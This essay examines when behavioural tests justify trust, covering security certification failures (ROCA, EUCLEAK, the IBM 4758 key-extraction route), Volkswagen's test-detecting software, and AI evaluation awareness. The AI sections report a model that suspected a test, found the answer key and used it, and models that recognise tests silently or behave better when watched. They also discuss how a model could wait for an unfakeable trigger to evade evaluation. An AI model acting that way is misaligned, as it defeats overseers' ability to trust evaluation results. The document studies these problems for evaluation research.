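The United States and Canada have a separate standard, FIPS 140-3, for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. It has four levels, and at the highest level, a module must detect attempts to break into it from any direction. FIPS 140-3 replaces FIPS 140-2, whose remaining certificates were due to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026.

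### How evaluators score an attack

Evaluators search for weaknesses in public sources and in the design documents, then try to exploit what they find. They give each possible attack points for the resources it needs. Suppose they discover a way to extract the master key from an electronic door lock. Under the general scoring table in version 3.1 of the Common Criteria's evaluation method, the attack might score as follows:

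| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 |
| Access | Easy to obtain | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 15 |

A product resists an enhanced-basic attacker if every workable attack scores at least 14, and a moderate attacker if every one scores at least 20. The lock could therefore pass at EAL4 but not at EAL5. (Smart cards have a table of their own, which scores the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it.)

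If someone later publishes a tool that lets a competent technician extract the key in a day with ordinary equipment, the score falls to 4 and the lock no longer resists even a basic attacker, although the lock itself hasn't changed. The scores also cover only the attacks that evaluators thought of, and the best-known failures of certified products came from easier attacks that nobody had noticed.

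### ROCA

RSA encryption uses two secret prime numbers, p and q. Anyone may know their product, but working backwards from the product to the primes should be practically impossible. Infineon, a German company, makes security chips for identity cards, laptops and login devices, and its software library generated the primes in an unusual way. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out that every prime had the form

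p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is the product of the first few dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 and so on), or more for longer keys, so an attacker can calculate it. A number of this form can't be divisible by any of those small primes, so the chip has far fewer candidates to test. But only k and a vary from one prime to the next. For a 512-bit key, k has 37 bits and a has 62, so each prime has only 99 bits of randomness instead of about 256.

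Because so much of each prime's structure was known, an attacker could guess part of the rest and calculate what remained using a method Don Coppersmith published in 1996. For the common 2048-bit keys, conference slides by Ansper (2017) give about 17 billion possible guesses, each taking a fifth of a second. Trying them all would take one processor core roughly 100 years, but an attacker can rent thousands of cores. According to *ROCA* (2017), a web page from CRoCS, the Czech research centre behind the discovery, breaking a 2048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 and a 1024-bit key $40 to $80. The attacker would need only the public key, not physical access to the card. These estimates soon became outdated when experts found a faster attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw*.

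Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw. In a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens with identity cards, about 55% had vulnerable keys. Estonia suspended the certificates on some 760,000 cards in November 2017 until their holders updated them.

The affected chips included models certified to FIPS 140-2 and to EAL5+. The security company RSA argued in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) that evaluators check whether a function has been implemented securely, and that they never evaluated whether Infineon's fast method for finding primes was sound. Even a close examination of the chip's random-number generator would not have revealed the flaw, because Infineon's method discarded randomness after the generator had produced it.

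Nemec and colleagues add that Infineon supplied the library for certification only as compiled files, without source code. If so, evaluators would have found it much harder to notice the formula. But evaluations at EAL4 and above normally include source code, so the laboratory may have seen more than the public certification report shows.

The researchers found the flaw without seeing the source code or compiled code. They generated large numbers of keys on the chips and noticed that the keys' remainders on division by small primes were unevenly distributed. In ROCA, behavioural evidence therefore exposed a flaw that an evaluation of the design had missed. Ordinary testing would not have been enough, since every key worked and every p was prime. Detecting the flaw required comparing many keys and knowing how properly random ones would look.

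Nemec and colleagues also complain that certification rewards secrecy. In the door-lock example, if the attack needed design information that the manufacturer classed as sensitive, it would score 7 more points, for a total of 22, and the same lock would pass at EAL5. There is some justification for the extra points, because secrecy does make an attack harder. But it also keeps away outsiders who might report a flaw, and Infineon's flawed library had been in use since at least 2012.

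### EUCLEAK

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, disclosed a different flaw in Infineon's library. It affected digital signatures made with elliptic curves, another form of cryptography. (In 2017 CRoCS had suggested elliptic curves as one way around ROCA, having found no fault in how the library generated those keys.)

Each signature needs a fresh secret number, t. If d is the owner's private key, z comes from the message and r and n are public, the chip calculates

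s = (z + r × d)/t mod n

and publishes s as part of the signature. Anyone who learns t can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = (s × t − z)/r mod n

Infineon's library divided by t using a version of Euclid's algorithm, a series of simple divisions whose number and pattern depend on t. For example, inverting 2 modulo 89 takes two divisions, but inverting 55 takes nine. The steps affect the chip's electromagnetic emissions, so an attacker with a probe close to the chip could use them to work out t.

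Roche demonstrated the attack on the YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to their accounts. An attacker would have to get the key, open it and take measurements for a few minutes with about $11,000 of equipment. heise's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports a medium severity score of 4.9 and says an attacker may also need the owner's username and password or PIN. Owners of older keys can't update the software to remove the flaw.

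Roche says the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of the Common Criteria. Laboratories at those levels are supposed to measure chips' emissions for this kind of leak, so finding the flaw, unlike the one in ROCA's formula, was clearly part of their job. Nobody has published a full explanation of why they missed it, and the detailed evaluation reports are confidential.

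Eighty evaluations sound like overwhelming evidence. If each had independently had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be

0.9^80 ≈ 0.02%

So either each evaluation had a very small chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluations were far from independent. Laboratories can reuse earlier results for parts of a product that haven't changed, and they check for much the same known attacks. If the first evaluators tested the longest and most obvious calculation for leaks but neglected the division, later ones could easily have done the same, much as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs.

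### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

When the NSA evaluated products under the Orange Book, its evaluators worked for the government that would use those products. Under the Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the manufacturer chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product. Murdoch and colleagues point out that this gives manufacturers a reason to look for a laboratory that asks fewer questions or works faster.

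Governments try to counter this by requiring laboratories to hold a licence and by having an official body review each laboratory's report before issuing the certificate. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and some laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

They also describe a product that lacked this official check, the Ingenico i3300, a shop terminal into which customers typed their PINs. The protection profile for such devices requires them to detect or resist any attempt to add equipment that records PINs. Yet a criminal could cut a small hole in the i3300's case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried card details and PINs unencrypted. A compartment at the back of the terminal had room for the recording device.

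A licensed laboratory had evaluated the i3300, but no government body had certified it. The British banks' association called such devices "Common Criteria evaluated", and manufacturers could still advertise them as certified. Murdoch and colleagues asked for the evaluation report and the name of the laboratory but received neither.

The secrecy of evaluation reports matters because banks have cited certification in fraud disputes with customers. A customer who denies making a payment can hardly challenge an evaluation if the bank won't release the report.

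### Certified parts and uncertified products

A certificate may cover only part of a product. The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect cryptographic keys, had the highest FIPS 140 rating, and layers of mesh and sensors guarded it against physical attack. But the evaluation left out the banking software that decided which operations users could perform, and an insider could use those operations to extract the keys.

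The software allowed a user to export a strong 112-bit key only if another 112-bit key encrypted it. It also supported older 56-bit keys, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility. A 112-bit key consists of two 56-bit halves, and the software treated a short key as a long one with identical halves. It did not check that the halves of a key belonged together. An attacker could therefore:

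1. have the device generate two short keys
2. work out both by trial and error, which took about two days in 2001
3. join half of one to half of the other, making an apparently strong key
4. export the bank's real keys encrypted under that key, and decrypt them.

The mesh and sensors were never triggered. In 1970, Ware had warned about combining certified and uncertified parts, and had recommended inspecting each system where it was installed, including its operators' procedures. Murdoch and colleagues observe that the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria certify only the design. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5, for example, received a C2 rating in 1995 as a computer without a network connection, although most businesses that bought it wanted a network.

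Certifying a design also doesn't guarantee that every copy works correctly. In 2013 researchers recovered the private keys of 184 Taiwanese identity cards, advertised as having passed FIPS 140-2, because some cards had faulty random-number generators.

Updates create a further problem because a Common Criteria certificate applies to only one version of a product, so a patched version may not be certified. Minor changes may need only a short review, but larger ones need a new evaluation, which takes time and money. In the meantime, customers who must use certified products may have to choose between a version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a certificate. When Roche disclosed EUCLEAK, Infineon had a corrected library, but as far as he knew, it had not yet passed an evaluation.

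### What certification achieves

A list of failures makes certification look worse than it is, because certified products that fail get a lot of attention, while flaws that a laboratory finds before a product goes on sale usually stay confidential. Researchers also have good reason to target widely used certified products, because breaking one attracts notice.

The best defence of certification is that it makes attacks harder. The EUCLEAK attack requires expertise and possession of the device, and Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, calls the work of reproducing it "particularly crafty". This is close to what attack potential is meant to achieve, since a thief who could only steal a YubiKey and plug it in would fail. ROCA supports this defence much less, because anyone could carry out the attack remotely for a modest sum. Without similar uncertified chips for comparison,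 nobody can say how much of the difficulty comes from certification and how much from manufacturers who would have built good products anyway.

Certification also forces manufacturers to write down what a product contains and what it is supposed to do. In slides on tracing the ROCA flaw, Janovsky shows that the public vulnerability database listed the faulty library in only one kind of security chip. A search of Common Criteria certificates found the same library version in another Infineon product, so the records helped show where the flaw had spread, even though they couldn't prevent it.

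### The new European rules

The EUCC, the European Union's voluntary scheme based on the Common Criteria, has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces member countries' separate schemes. Its "substantial" certificates cover resistance to basic attackers, and its "high" certificates cover resistance to stronger attackers. A national authority must issue each "high" certificate or authorise another body to do so. Manufacturers still choose and pay their laboratories.

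The scheme does more about flaws discovered after certification. Certificates normally last at most five years, and holders must watch for new vulnerabilities and analyse how they affect the product. A company can also have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product, so that it can release an urgent fix before a full reassessment. The FDA's change control plans for medical AI solve a similar problem.

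The Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, covering most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to design products securely, handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates, generally for at least five years. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, though the Commission can require certification for critical ones such as smart cards.

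The Act's reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents.

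This gives security something like the pharmacovigilance that medicine has had since the 1960s, except that manufacturers must report attacks rather than suspected flaws. Researchers told Infineon about the ROCA flaw in February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. The new duty would not have required Infineon to report the flaw during that time unless it had learned that somebody was exploiting it.

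## What can tests show about a system that recognises the test?

Evaluators usually assume that a product behaves the same way for them as it does for customers. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software checked whether a regulator might be testing them and relaxed some of the emission controls once it had ruled that out.

### How Volkswagen's software ruled out a test

Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Reducing one often increases the other. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine, for example, cuts NOx but makes more soot, which puts more strain on the filter that traps it. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) cites a complaint by New York's attorney general that Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the required standard was 120,000. Letting the cars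 emit more NOx reduced the strain on the filter.

Regulators measured emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car's wheels turn while the car stays still. The driver followed a published speed profile. The main American one, FTP-75, takes about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Publishing the profile makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly what a test looks like.

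Contag and colleagues studied the software, along with technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. If temperatures and air pressure were within set limits when the engine started, the software began in a clean mode, which the documents call the "acoustic condition". It then compared the distance the car had covered since setting off with upper and lower limits stored for every moment of up to seven test profiles. A driver who covers 11 miles in ten minutes, for instance, can't be following the FTP-75 profile. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every profile, the software switched to its normal mode, in which some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

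Volkswagen's software treated a drive as a test until something ruled that out, so nearly all its mistakes were harmless to the company. When it misclassified an ordinary drive as a test, the car ran cleaner than it needed to.

### How the cheating came to light

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to use portable equipment to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. A BMW on similar routes mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the difference.

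These results, published in 2014, showed that the laboratory figures were misleading but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that December. California's regulator kept testing and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that it had used a "defeat device", the legal term for a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal driving. The device was software, installed in about 11 million cars worldwide.

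Contag and colleagues later wrote a program that searches engine software for comparisons with test profiles. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 versions. Four versions also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a dynamometer. These four were apparently released in December 2014, when California was already investigating.

The search program could find only the kind of cheating it was written to find, so it would have missed the Fiat 500X, which used a timer. The European laboratory test took about 20 minutes, and the Fiat's software cleaned out its NOx trap less often after 26 minutes and 40 seconds. Contag and colleagues found the timer by reading the car's software and documentation themselves. Fiat Chrysler denied that its diesel cars could detect a test.

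Regulators responded by making tests less predictable. Within days of Volkswagen's admission, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers it might test cars under any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have also had to pass a road test of 90 to 120 minutes in towns, in the countryside and on motorways. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, but the EU has since reduced this allowance.

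### Can AI models tell when they are in a test?

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model can develop this ability without anyone programming it, unlike the test detector that Bosch programmed into Volkswagen's engine computers. Tests often have an artificial style, and models learn a great deal about tests from their training text.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web-research test. The questions were so oddly specific that the model suspected it was being tested. It guessed which test it was, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe and colleagues stress that signs of a test can change what a model does even if its "awareness" is nothing like consciousness.

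Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models questions about which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

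Those models were answering a direct question, so their answers don't show that they would think of a test unprompted. Researchers often measure this by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show which model is more aware. Anthropic does report that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than the company's earlier models. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

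### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of recognition in models' internal activity in about 26% of problems in a coding test, 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that rates of evaluation awareness are significant and that the model doesn't always put that awareness into words.

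In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared internal and written signs of test awareness in six openly available models. The internal measure could distinguish test questions from real users' messages in every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no written sign of awareness. The two measures barely agreed on which questions seemed like tests, and for four of the six models their correlation was no stronger than the best one obtained with a random internal measure. The internal measure may partly reflect style, since test questions and casual messages differ in many ways. Even so, a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

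Researchers may also see only part of a model's reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports very few mentions of testing in the visible reasoning, but the researchers had limited access to most models' reasoning.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information that a user needs. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions across 26 kinds of test fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also reasoned more about being tested, which might have explained some of the improvement. So the researchers altered that reasoning and, as Vishwarupe and colleagues recount, found that covert actions became more common when they suppressed thoughts about testing and less common when they inserted such thoughts.

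Other results show a weaker link between recognising a test and behaving differently. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic noted that wondering about a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings compared. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one group found that models' statements about testing had little effect on their behaviour, and another found that recognising a test and acting on it vary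 independently.

A high rate of evaluation awareness makes good test results harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that a model is misbehaving elsewhere. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model mentioned testing so often. OpenAI warned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

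### The unsafe twin

Suppose a safe model and an unsafe one act identically in every situation an evaluator can create. Let U mean that the model is unsafe, S that it is safe, and r the test results. By Bayes' theorem,

P(U | r) = P(r | U) × P(U) / [P(r | U) × P(U) + P(r | S) × P(S)]

Both models are equally likely to produce any given result, so P(r | U) equals P(r | S). These terms cancel in Bayes' rule, and since P(U) and P(S) add up to 1, P(U | r) equals P(U), the probability the evaluator started with.

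The imitation has to be very good for this to hold. Suppose the evaluator initially puts the probability that the model is unsafe at 10%, and an unsafe model would fail 1 test in 1,000. An unsafe model would then have about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so passing all of them lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If an unsafe model would fail only 1 test in 100,000, the same record lowers the probability only to 9.7%.

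Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls the problem "normative indistinguishability" and illustrates it with three imaginary agents crossing a grid that contains lava and a bridge. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts. The first agent avoids lava everywhere, the second relies on the guardrails and makes mistakes without them, and the third takes dangerous shortcuts when they are missing. All three pass, so the tests can't distinguish the safe agent from the fragile one or the one that behaves well only under test conditions.

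Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that tests cover finitely many situations, that models can respond to signs of a test, and that two models exist that behave the same in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. The theorem depends mostly on the last assumption. To show that this assumption is plausible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when the prompt made clear that it was being tested and to behave differently otherwise.

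Liu's 2026 conference paper, *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, also covers situations that would be revealing but that evaluators can reach only rarely. If each independent test episode has a probability e of reaching such a situation, an evaluator needs about 3/e episodes for a 95% chance of reaching one, by the rule of three.

Liu proves that the number of episodes an evaluator needs grows in inverse proportion to how often a situation arises. For a situation that arises once in 100,000 episodes, an evaluator needs about 300,000. If the situation were equally common in use, an assistant that holds 10 million conversations a day would encounter it about 100 times a day.

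Volkswagen's cars were easy to catch by this measure. They polluted on most ordinary drives, so e was close to 1 once engineers tested them outside the laboratory.

### What has to connect tests with use

Liu concludes that behavioural tests can certify a system for use only with a bridge assumption that the results will carry over from the tests to use. Regulators make such an assumption when they apply the results of adult drug trials to children. Evaluators can support it by testing the system in more of the situations that arise in use, as regulators did when they tested cars on the road. They can also rely on limits to how the system's behaviour can vary, as engineers do when they break one wing in a test and apply the result to other wings. Or they can use trustworthy evidence other than behaviour, such as the engine software that Contag and colleagues read.

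A bridge assumption can also be a number. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine a model that schemes in 5% of tests, when the acceptable limit in use is 10%. The model appears to pass, but if recognising tests suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%. The certificate therefore depends on assuming that the gap between tests and use is at most 5 points, which a test score alone can't show.

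### How likely is an unsafe twin?

The argument shows that an unsafe twin is possible, but that is true of almost anything. Someone could describe a painkiller that works only for people enrolled in trials, but nobody worries about it because no known chemistry would let a pill respond to enrolment. The probability of an unsafe twin depends on what might produce one. Volkswagen had a motive and a supplier that wrote the code. Santos-Grueiro's model shows that training can produce a twin when somebody intends it, but not how often training does so by accident.

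A model that wanted to avoid detection would also face the problem that Volkswagen's engineers solved with one-sided errors. Even the best models sometimes confuse tests with real use, so it would have to behave well whenever a test was plausible, including in much of its real use, or risk misbehaving in a test. It could avoid this by waiting for a signal that testers can't fake, such as a message signed with a secret cryptographic key. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) includes a proof that evaluators with realistic computing power can't detect some triggers of this kind from behaviour alone.

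More realistic tests reduce the room for differences. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

V ≤ √(2I)

where V is the largest possible difference between tests and use in the probability of any action, and I measures how much the model's observations reveal about which setting it is in. If tests were indistinguishable from use, both would be zero. If the available clues allowed a model to guess correctly 60% of the time, I would be about 0.02 and V at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. That is too loose to rule out a rare disaster. To keep the difference below 1 in 1,000, even the best guesser could be right no more than about 50.05% of the time.

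Evaluators can make tests more like real use by building them from records of real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a method in which researchers take a real conversation, remove the last answer and have a new model write its own. Using an internal measure, Anthropic rarely found signs of test recognition in real conversations, so models should be less likely to recognise these replays as tests than invented scenarios. But a replay can't show what a model would do over several further steps with live access to someone's computer, or in a situation that no user has yet created.

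## Which conditions made behavioural evidence enough?

Volkswagen's laboratory results misled regulators because the cars' software could distinguish a test from ordinary driving. Other certificates failed for other reasons. Asking what would have had to be different in each case gives seven conditions that behavioural evidence relies on.

### Before release

The tests have to sample the situations that arise in use. Monkeys tolerated the drug TGN1412 because their version of the cells that harmed the human volunteers lacked the drug's target, and Boeing's simulator tests left out the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that machine learning normally assumes that the data in training, testing and use match, although what counts as representative depends on time and place. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025)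 gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It sold well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best.

Repeating much the same test adds little, as Salako and Zhao show for reactor shutdown software. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a program is perfect, and a 5% chance that it is imperfect and its tests all pass or fail together. In the worst case, a program of the imperfect kind fails just over once in 10,000 demands, so it has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. However long the clean record, the assessor's guaranteed confidence that the program fails less often than that can't rise above

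0.5/(0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 91%

If an assessor sees no chance that the system is perfect, a very long clean record may lower the guaranteed confidence, because it starts to suggest that the tests are repeating one another.

The system also has to stay the same between testing and use. A lithium tablet made next year will contain the same substance as the tablets in the trials, but Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a software update. Aviation regulators require approval for such changes, and an order from the FAA (2003) set out procedures for changing software that the agency had already approved. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying a driverless car's record over to a new version, which depend on assumptions about improvement. Without some such assumption, the old record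 is not evidence about the new version. For example, if an assessor is 95% sure that the old version fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the same limit.

Behavioural evidence was enough only when the system did not respond strategically to being tested and nobody was searching for its failures. Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests, and the ROCA flaw mattered only because someone could search for weak keys. No amount of ordinary testing could measure the risk in either case.

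For behavioural evidence to be enough, testing must be able to demonstrate the failure rate that people will tolerate. Waymo's cars have driven far enough to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers, but not their death rate. All the world's airliners would have to fly for about 60 years to show that one system meets the limit for catastrophic failures. Developers can cite a program's service history as evidence, and an FAA research report recommends a minimum length for that history, based on the statistics in the rules for airliners.

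A gradual release makes this condition easier to meet, because short forecasts need less evidence. After 1,000 hours without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 91% chance of another 100 without one, compared with 50% for another 1,000. Bishop and colleagues have worked out a more careful version for driverless cars, in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative forecast for the next limited period.

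### After release

Failures need to be limited, noticeable and reversible. Thalidomide's damage was permanent, and doctors saw it only months after the mother had taken the drug. Durán's example from software is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its error messages were cryptic, its operators weren't trained well enough to interpret them, and it had no backup mechanism to stop an overdose when the software failed.

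Noticing a failure helps only if somebody then withdraws or repairs the product. Rofecoxib stayed on sale for four years after Merck's own trial showed more heart attacks, and the 737 MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash.

The assessor has to be independent and able to refuse approval. Thalidomide harmed few babies in the United States largely because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better safety data and never approved it. The FAA, by contrast, had let Boeing approve the crucial safety analysis of MCAS. The assessor also has to know enough to see when to refuse, and Bloomfield warns that reviewers can mistake a document's fluency and coherence for their own understanding of a system.

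### How four fields compare

None of the four fields below meets all seven conditions. Where a condition is missing or only partly met, the table shows what people use instead. "Ordinary software" means programs such as office tools and phone apps, along with conventional control software outside aircraft.

| Condition | Drugs | Aircraft | Ordinary software | Security products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
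| Tests sample the situations of use | Partly. Doctors use pharmacology to extend results to patients whom trials left out | Partly. Engineers use physics and failure analysis for situations they can't fly | Partly. Testers work from requirements when they lack data on use | No. Attackers choose the inputs, so evaluators search for weaknesses |
| The system stays the same | Yes | Mostly. Regulators approve changes | No. Developers retest new versions | Partly. A certificate covers one version, and patches may need a review |
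| It does not respond strategically to tests, and nobody is searching for its failures | Yes | Mostly. Separate security rules deal with sabotage | Often not. Developers patch the flaws that attackers find | No. Evaluators assume an attacker of a stated strength |
| Testing can demonstrate the tolerable failure rate | For common harms. Surveillance looks for rare ones | No. Makers use redundancy and development assurance | For modest rates. Critical programs need reviews, backups or proofs | No. Evaluators score how hard each known attack would be |
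| Failures are limited, noticed and reversible | Mostly. Some injuries are permanent, so trials start with small doses and few people | Noticed, but rarely limited or reversible. Designers ensure that no single failure causes a crash | Often. Critical systems need backups that limit the harm | Often not. A stolen key may leave no trace, so designers limit what each key can open |
| Monitoring leads to withdrawal or repair | Yes, though it can take years | Yes, through investigations and binding orders | Usually, through bug reports and updates | Partly. Owners have to replace hardware that can't be updated |
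| The assessor is independent and can refuse | Yes | Partly. Makers do much of the work under legal limits | Rarely. Customers rely on contracts and reputation | Partly. Makers pay the laboratory, and an official body reviews its report |

Drugs come closest to meeting all the conditions. Aircraft are a poor example of trust based on behaviour alone, because where they don't meet a condition, certification relies mostly on mechanistic evidence or development assurance. The conditions can partly make up for one another. In Bishop's calculation for avionics, a fairly high initial failure rate is tolerable if failures seldom cause accidents and developers fix each fault quickly.

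This list comes mostly from things that went wrong, so it could miss a condition that every case happened to meet.

### Does a test need a theory behind it?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, think there is such a condition. They argue that regulators can rely on tests only if a causal theory links the results to future performance. For crash tests, their example is Newton's second law:

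F = m × a

A car that hits a barrier more slowly decelerates less sharply, so the force on it is smaller. If a car withstands a crash at 50 km/h, engineers can therefore infer that it would withstand one at any lower speed. An example for drugs is weight-based dosing, where each patient gets a fixed amount per kilogram of body weight. With a hypothesis about how weight affects the drug's action, investigators can decide which patients to include and apply the results to future patients of similar weight.

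A neural network has no such equation. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy on six requests, in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". A toy that refused all requests containing that word would pass, but it might still explain bomb-making to a child who asked without using the word. They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how such a system will behave.

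The crash-test example is weaker than it looks. In the 1990s, American airbags killed dozens of children and small adults in low-speed crashes they would probably have survived without an airbag. Newton's law was correct but did not account for the airbag, and a test at 50 km/h with a dummy the size of an average man could not reveal the danger to smaller people in slower crashes.

The claim about drugs has a bigger difficulty. Doctors prescribe many common drugs to adults in the same dose whatever they weigh, and investigators showed that lithium works without knowing how it works. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain, and ask only for the best causal theory available at the time. But the best theory of how lithium steadies mood explains rather little. If such a theory is good enough, then knowing that a network's parameters are fixed and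 that it always uses the same camera should presumably count for something too.

They also cite thalidomide as a case where regulators lacked proper scientific measurements. That is true, but the reforms that followed required better trials, not an explanation of a drug's effects. Researchers did not identify the main protein through which thalidomide damages limbs until 2010.

Investigators need some idea of what could change a drug's effect. They consider a patient's age, kidney function and other medicines, but ignore the colour of the hospital's walls. In this weaker sense, they use causal knowledge to choose the sample, even when the drug's mechanism is unknown.

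Random sampling can do much of the remaining work. The toy passes because somebody wrote six unrepresentative requests. Suppose the regulator instead drew 300 at random from the requests children really make, and that 1 in 50 of those was dangerous but did not contain "help". The chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.98^300 ≈ 99.8%

and nobody would need to know why the toy failed. Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers will keep modifying a system until it passes. This is a real danger. If 20 useless modifications each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A regulator can draw fresh requests for each attempt and limit the number of attempts, but no sample drawn today includes what children will start asking next year.

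### Trusting a record without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine shouldn't require AI systems to provide explanations that it often lacks for its own treatments. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Medical theories are much less dependable, and about half of the drugs that reach the final stage of trials fail. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

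London wants regulators to restrict each AI system to tasks at which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate systems a "lethal prejudice", because patients would die of missed diagnoses. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

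*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a similar view, computational reliabilism, which *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) had set out for computer simulations. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a system's results if they come from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Explanations don't remove the need for reliability, because the program that produces an explanation may be opaque too. If a heat map highlights the edge of a mole as the reason for a diagnosis of skin cancer, the doctor still needs grounds for thinking that the network used the edge.

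Durán and Jongsma assess reliability through comparisons with known solutions and experiments, checks that a result isn't an artefact of the model, the history of similar methods, and expert judgement. They don't think a reliable result settles what to do. If a system warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of this compelling but still see reasons for fear.

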